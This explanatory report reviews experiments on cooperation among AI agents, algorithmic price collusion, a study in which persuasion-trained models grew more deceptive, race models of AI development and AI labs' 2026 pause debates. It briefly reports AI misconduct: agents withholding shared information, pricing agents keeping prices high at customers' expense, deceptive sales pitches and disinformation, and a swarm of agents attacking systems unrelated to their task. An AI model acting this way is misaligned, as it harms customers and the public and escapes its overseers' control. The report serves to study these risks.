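Experiments can show which of these obstacles hinder real AI agents. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five copies of a language model in charge of a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private, saw what the others had taken and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent could safely take 10 tons a month. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fish died out. The researchers also ran versions of the problem with a pasture and a polluted river.

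GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models and kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent, but most of the models failed every time, often in the first month. Many seemed unable to predict the long-term effects of their catches, and they did better when the instructions asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer that acted only for its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33 per cent.

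Newer models seem to manage such a lake better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, on a similar fishery in which each agent also needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. Without any laws, the fishery and at least one agent lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, averaged over the eight models. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures also include the pasture and the river, where the models did worse.

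Rehm then let the agents propose, test and vote on laws written as short computer programs, and the simulation enforced whatever passed. A run counted as a success if the fishery lasted and nobody starved.

| Fish available | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five agents | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Eventually enough for only four | 0% | 2.5% |

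The improvement when fish were plentiful is encouraging, although it could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. When fish were scarce, the agents could write laws that would have saved the group, but they would not pass them. About 17 per cent of their proposals would have expelled an agent named on the ballot, and fewer than 2 per cent of those passed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion laws it had written 85 per cent of the time when they removed another agent and 3 per cent when they removed Qwen itself.

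Votes also depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a separate test, the same expulsion law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Voters who could read the full code voted much the same way, even though most described the expulsion in their own words. So making laws readable does not guarantee that voters will weigh the consequences.

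Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest setting from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The first let the agents reason for longer, and every success then involved removing someone. The second gave the group a common fund of 100 units at the start, which the agents could share out by law. All five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs with the fund. This fits the bargaining theorems, since outside money lets a group compensate people who would otherwise have reason to block a deal.

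### When helping is free

In the fishery, the agents' interests partly conflict. Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed that conflict in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and needed four pieces to complete each task. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asked for whatever it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in twenty rounds.

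Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as this program. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent, while o3, a stronger model, reached only 17 per cent. When the researchers made the system answer every request automatically, o3 rose to 95 per cent, which shows that it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached just 15 per cent. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had held back.

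Yadav and colleagues conclude that some capable models withhold information even when they gain nothing by it. This conclusion calls for some caution in the case of o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17 per cent of the possible output when the system made requests on its behalf. The flood of automatic requests may have confused it. The eight models tested also date from 2025 and are too few to establish how capability and cooperation are related in general.

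### What contracts change

More capable AI agents do not reliably cooperate more when cooperating means giving something up. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents played once and had no way to make a deal, all the models, large and small, defected every time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share an energy supply, notes that stronger reasoning has not reliably produced cooperation in earlier experiments.

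Tewolde and colleagues then added four devices that people use to get one another to cooperate: repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both players sign a contract that transfers 1.5 from a lone defector to the other player, each ends up with 1.5 when only one defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

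A mediator can achieve the same result by deciding for any player who asks it to. For example, it could cooperate on behalf of both players if both ask, and defect on behalf of a player who asks alone. Asking is then safe, much like handing in one of Tennenholtz's programs.

Contracts and mediators were best at getting the agents to cooperate. Repeated play worked much less well when the agents kept changing partners. When the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards whichever models earned most, these mechanisms produced even more cooperation. Most agents explained their choices at least partly by their own interests, so they had not needed to become kinder to cooperate.

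Without such devices, the same kind of selection can do the opposite. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies as computer programs, some selfish and others public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. The agents could not talk to or recognise one another.

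| Game | Share of possible welfare, groups of 4 | Share of possible welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs half the group's help | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

In the first game, the group doubles every contribution and shares it equally. A contributor gets back half of what they put in if the group has four members, but only about 3 per cent if it has 64. Members of the larger group therefore have a much stronger reason to be selfish, however intelligent they are. The simulation is a reason for concern about anonymous agents with no institutions, but it provides little evidence of what the strongest models would do if they could negotiate.

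The experiments suggest that more capable agents follow their incentives more closely. That helps in a shared fishery, where even a selfish agent has some reason to preserve the stock, and when a contract makes it in an agent's interest to cooperate, but not when agents gain by defecting and nothing prevents it. In these experiments, a computer enforced the contracts by transferring points. The results therefore show that AI agents can use good enforcement, but they do not show who would provide it outside the laboratory.

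### Who gains when agents agree?

Agents that learn to cooperate may do so at other people's expense. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in laboratory markets and at German petrol stations. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early, like the strategy agents that never discovered what they could gain by undercutting each other.

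Hadfield and Koh also describe a less obvious way that AI could keep prices high. A company might sell the same AI agent to several competing firms, and those firms would value it more if it was good at keeping prices up when dealing with copies of itself. The firms would not need to speak to each other, or even know why their profits had risen.

Most of the cooperation experiments do not count effects on outsiders. In the river scenario that Piatti and colleagues used, for example, the agents are factory owners who decide how much to pollute, and nobody who drinks the water takes part. A high score means that the agents did well by one another. An experiment would need to include customers or neighbours who could be harmed to test whether better agreements among agents are good for everyone they affect.

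Shoppers could have agents too, which would make it easier to compare prices and switch away from expensive sellers. Hadfield and Koh expect this to reduce the effort of buying things, but an agent may misunderstand what its owner wants. If such mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market. But if millions of people use the same agent and it favours one marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

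### What economists do not know

Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can simply replace people with AI agents in their existing models. Some experiments suggest that language models have consistent preferences, but this is disputed. Small differences between people and AI agents could also grow large when many agents interact, and researchers have few good tests of how AI agents behave in groups.

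Enforcement may be the greatest uncertainty. A person who breaks a contract has a legal name and usually some property that a court can take, but AI agents have no comparable system of identity. Governments could require every agent to have a registered owner who answers for what it does. Owners might then be liable for actions they could not foresee, and courts are often reluctant to impose that kind of liability. Governments could instead let agents own assets and be sued, but somebody would then have to make sure the assets stayed where a court could seize them.

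Reputation raises similar problems. A record of past behaviour can keep agents honest only if they can't erase it or start again under another name. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if they stay in the game for a long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. They also warn that keeping every record for ever might lead customers to crowd towards a few agents with long histories and never try a better newcomer.

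## Does competition over AI wear away restraint?

Alexander counts companies' need to please their customers among the restraints on harmful competition. This restraint fails when a company can win customers by misleading them, as in his story of the coffee growers and the pesticide. Two Stanford researchers tested whether an AI that learns to win customers also learns to mislead them.

### Training a model to win

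In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, working from short biographies, played twenty people who commented on both versions and picked one.

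The researchers trained models in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience had picked. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against the untrained ones on 1,024 new examples of each task, and the researchers used GPT-4o to check their messages for falsehoods and other harms.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, and the sales figure is in percentage points while the deception figure is a relative increase. With the method that produced the deception figure, Llama won 55.9 per cent of customers instead of an even half, which is 5.9 percentage points more, or a relative increase of about 12 per cent. Its share of deceptive pitches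 rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a relative increase of 14 per cent but only about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and found between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent of them deceptive, so the rise could easily be noise.

The social media results are stronger. With the second method, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. But Llama's posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any extra customers. So success and dishonesty often rose together, but either could rise without the other.

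El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models gained at least as much support on average in most tasks, but several of the harms disappeared or shrank:

| Average change in harmful messages | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
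| Populist campaign rhetoric | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |

The researchers also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that simulated audiences can predict which pitch people will like, but it does not show that people liked the deceptive pitches. Nobody in the test had to spend money or live with the product, whereas real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrications in ways their simulated ones could not.

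Suppose two sellers share 10,000 customers equally. If one trains its model as El and Zou did, that seller gets about 5,590 customers. If the other does the same, each is back to 5,000, and customers see slightly more false claims. This has the same structure as the polluted lake, but it is an inference from the results, because the experiment did not let rival sellers keep adapting to each other.

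Some restraint also came from outside the market. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

AI developers may be competing for a prize that only one of them can win, unlike sellers, who can share a market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

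A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise *s* as far as Δ/*e* before the follower has a reason to overtake. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

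If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, cutting safety a little makes winning only slightly more likely. *n* such teams settle on a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if that is lower. A team that knows its own skill *c* but not its rival's chooses *c*/(1 + *e*) in a two-team race, so weak teams gamble. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the average chances of disaster are:

| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | Both know both |
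|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find it surprising that information raises the danger. In these examples, most of the harm comes from teams learning about themselves. Also learning about the rival sometimes helps a little, because a team with a long lead can take fewer risks. Adding teams raises the danger too. At an enmity of 0.5, four teams that know nothing have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while two have none. If *μ* doubles, so that skill matters more than taking risks, the chance for four teams falls to zero.

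The leading AI companies look uncomfortably like the model's two well-informed teams in a close race. They publish their test scores, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything, that safety work always slows a team down and that everyone knows the exact risk. In reality, some safety work makes AI more useful to customers, and a company can stay in business after losing one year's race.

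Transparency could still help people reach agreements despite this result. A pact to be careful depends on knowing whether rivals are keeping to it, while the danger in the model comes from knowing how strong everyone is. Inspectors could report whether a company follows its safety rules without revealing how good its next AI system will be.

### When is a race a trap?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Dasdan sets out five conditions for a trap that competitors cannot easily leave:

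1. Several independent parties make their own decisions.
2. Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. They would all be better off if everyone held back than if everyone pressed ahead.
5. Agreements to hold back are hard to enforce.

When the third and fourth conditions hold, the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to press ahead. Dasdan originally treated the conditions as necessary for this result too, but corrected this in November 2026, because they are necessary only when the parties are all alike.

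The title refers to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would be working 15 hours a week within a century. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan suggests that firms used the gains to outproduce one another instead of giving their workers more free time. If so, competition has already used up some of the spare resources that Alexander hoped would restrain it. But people may also have preferred higher pay to shorter hours. Hours also kept falling in most European countries after 1980, when American hours levelled off, and Dasdan cites research that attributes most of the difference to regulations that unions had fought for.

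AI companies clearly meet the first condition, and they meet the second if faster development puts pressure on rivals and adds to risks that everyone shares. The third is more doubtful. Suppose a company gets 3 if it and its rival both pause, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. If it would get 4 by racing while its rival paused, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will always race. But suppose it would get only 2, because it fears what it might build in a hurry. It would then pause whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to pause.

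Dasdan thinks it plausible that a company always does better by racing, but he does not establish it, and he cites researchers who disagree. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, it may be enough to show each company that the others have stopped, without the punishment for racing that a prisoner's dilemma would require.

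The fourth condition could fail for a company that expects to win. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and racing brings a 15 per cent risk of disaster. A joint pause would cut the risk to 5 per cent but leave the leader with half the prize. If the leader treats a disaster as no worse than losing the prize, racing is worth 51 to it and pausing is worth 47.5. Counting a disaster as a loss of 100 lowers those values to 36 and 42.5, which makes pausing the better choice. Dasdan replies that no company knows it will win and that leads may not last. But he admits that his case relies on companies taking the risk of catastrophe seriously in their decisions.

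For the fifth condition, Dasdan works out when parties can police themselves by threatening to race forever after anyone is caught cheating. Let *G* be what a party gains by cheating for one period, *v* what it gains each period from everyone's cooperation, *ψ* the chance of catching a cheat, and δ how much the party values the next period's payoff compared with this one's. Cooperation can last if

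(1 − δ) × *G* ≤ δ × *ψ* × *v*.

On the polluted lake, *G* is $299 and *v* is $700. If the farmers always catch a cheat, the threshold is about 30 per cent, as before. If they catch a cheat only a tenth of the time, they must value next month's money at 81 per cent or more of this month's.

Most companies are more patient than that. One that values next month's profits at 99 per cent of this month's, and has an even chance of being caught, would cheat only if it stood to gain more than about 50 times its monthly benefit from cooperating. But the threat of punishment fails if a single secret sprint could end the race for good, because there would be no later months in which to punish the winner. So the people who most fear that one system could get decisively ahead have the most reason to doubt that companies can police themselves.

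Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and judges it harder to control on most of eight criteria. Nuclear inspectors can look for physical materials, whereas developers can copy a model in moments, and the same model may serve both a hospital and an army. However, large training runs need data centres that are partly visible from outside. Dasdan's comparisons are qualitative judgements. States also sometimes sign a treaty with no system of verification, as they did for biological weapons.

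His clearest example of competition weakening a restraint is the war in Ukraine. By one account he cites, about nine in ten attacks with exploding drones fail because of jamming or distance, so both sides have a strong reason to build drones that don't need a pilot's signal. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and hit a target without human help after locking on to it. Ukraine's stated policy still requires a human to make the final decision. The restraint has narrowed but survived so far, and neither side would necessarily gain from a joint limit.

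### Pledges and pauses

The AI companies' own record gives evidence on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and in June it backed an international pause on certain conditions. One would expect both decisions from a company that is willing to stop only if others do too. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

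In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown, on the same day the company reported how much work its AI agents were doing (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei then gave two reasons to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but he feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

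Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act alone and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, though he warned that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify their compliance.

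At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

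In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve AI capabilities. He wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would do none of this, so either the delay did Anthropic little harm or the company expected something in return. Amodei offers one explanation, the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. This would make restraint partly profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect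 but points out that it works well only if the company stays near the front, and that staying there also draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence.

There is evidence that the delay set Anthropic back only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic put off one stage of training but continued the rest of its research. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

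Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months. Researchers would meanwhile keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

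Outsiders also find it hard to tell a real pause from a convenient one. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a sham. A third defended the decision not to stop altogether, arguing that if a company sees an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it builds the technology, but only 60 per cent if a rival does, then leaving the race looks like a mistake. But each company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, they will all keep going, even though they cannot all be the most careful.

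### The price of six weeks

The faster AI improves, the further a company falls behind when it pauses. Suppose that two companies are level and one of them stops all its research for six weeks, which is much more than Anthropic did. The first two rates in the table's first column are close to those at which the length of task AI can complete has doubled, and the third is faster.

| Capability doubles every | Rival's lead after six weeks | Time a secret racer needs to get 15% ahead |
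|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 15% | 6 weeks |
| 4 months | 27% | 24 days |
| 2 months | 61% | 12 days |

The paused company is six weeks behind in every row, but it misses more progress in those six weeks when the rate is faster. By the same arithmetic, a delay of two or three days puts a company only about 1 or 2 per cent behind at the four-month rate, which helps to explain why Anthropic could accept its own delay. The figures hold only if the company learns nothing from its rival while it waits.

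The competitive loop could wear away restraint because the more AI speeds up research, the further behind a company falls if it pauses alone. Each pause is then harder to justify to investors than the last, even if nobody at the company has become less worried about safety.

Faster progress can also make a joint pause more valuable. Suppose it takes three months to check that AI is safe after each doubling of its capability, and that researchers can check only one doubling at a time. If capability doubles every seven months, they keep up and gain little from a pause. If it doubles every two months, the six doublings in a year take 18 months to check, so researchers end the year six months behind. A six-month pause by everyone would let them catch up without changing any company's position relative to its rivals.

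Faster progress raises both *G*, the gain from cheating, and *v*, the benefit of cooperating, in Dasdan's condition. Whether cooperation becomes easier or harder depends on which grows faster, and nobody has measured either. Calls for a slowdown became louder as research sped up, which is some evidence that *v* is growing. But companies also have to catch cheats sooner. If inspectors took six weeks to notice a secret training run, the cheat would get 15 per cent ahead at the slowest rate in the table and 61 per cent ahead at the fastest. To limit the gain to 15 per cent at the fastest rate, inspectors would have to notice within 12 days.

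A pause among American companies alone would also use up their lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A six-week pause would take about a quarter of the lower figure. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race permitted. Either plan would eventually need a way for each country to check what the other is training, which a hotline for reporting incidents does not provide.
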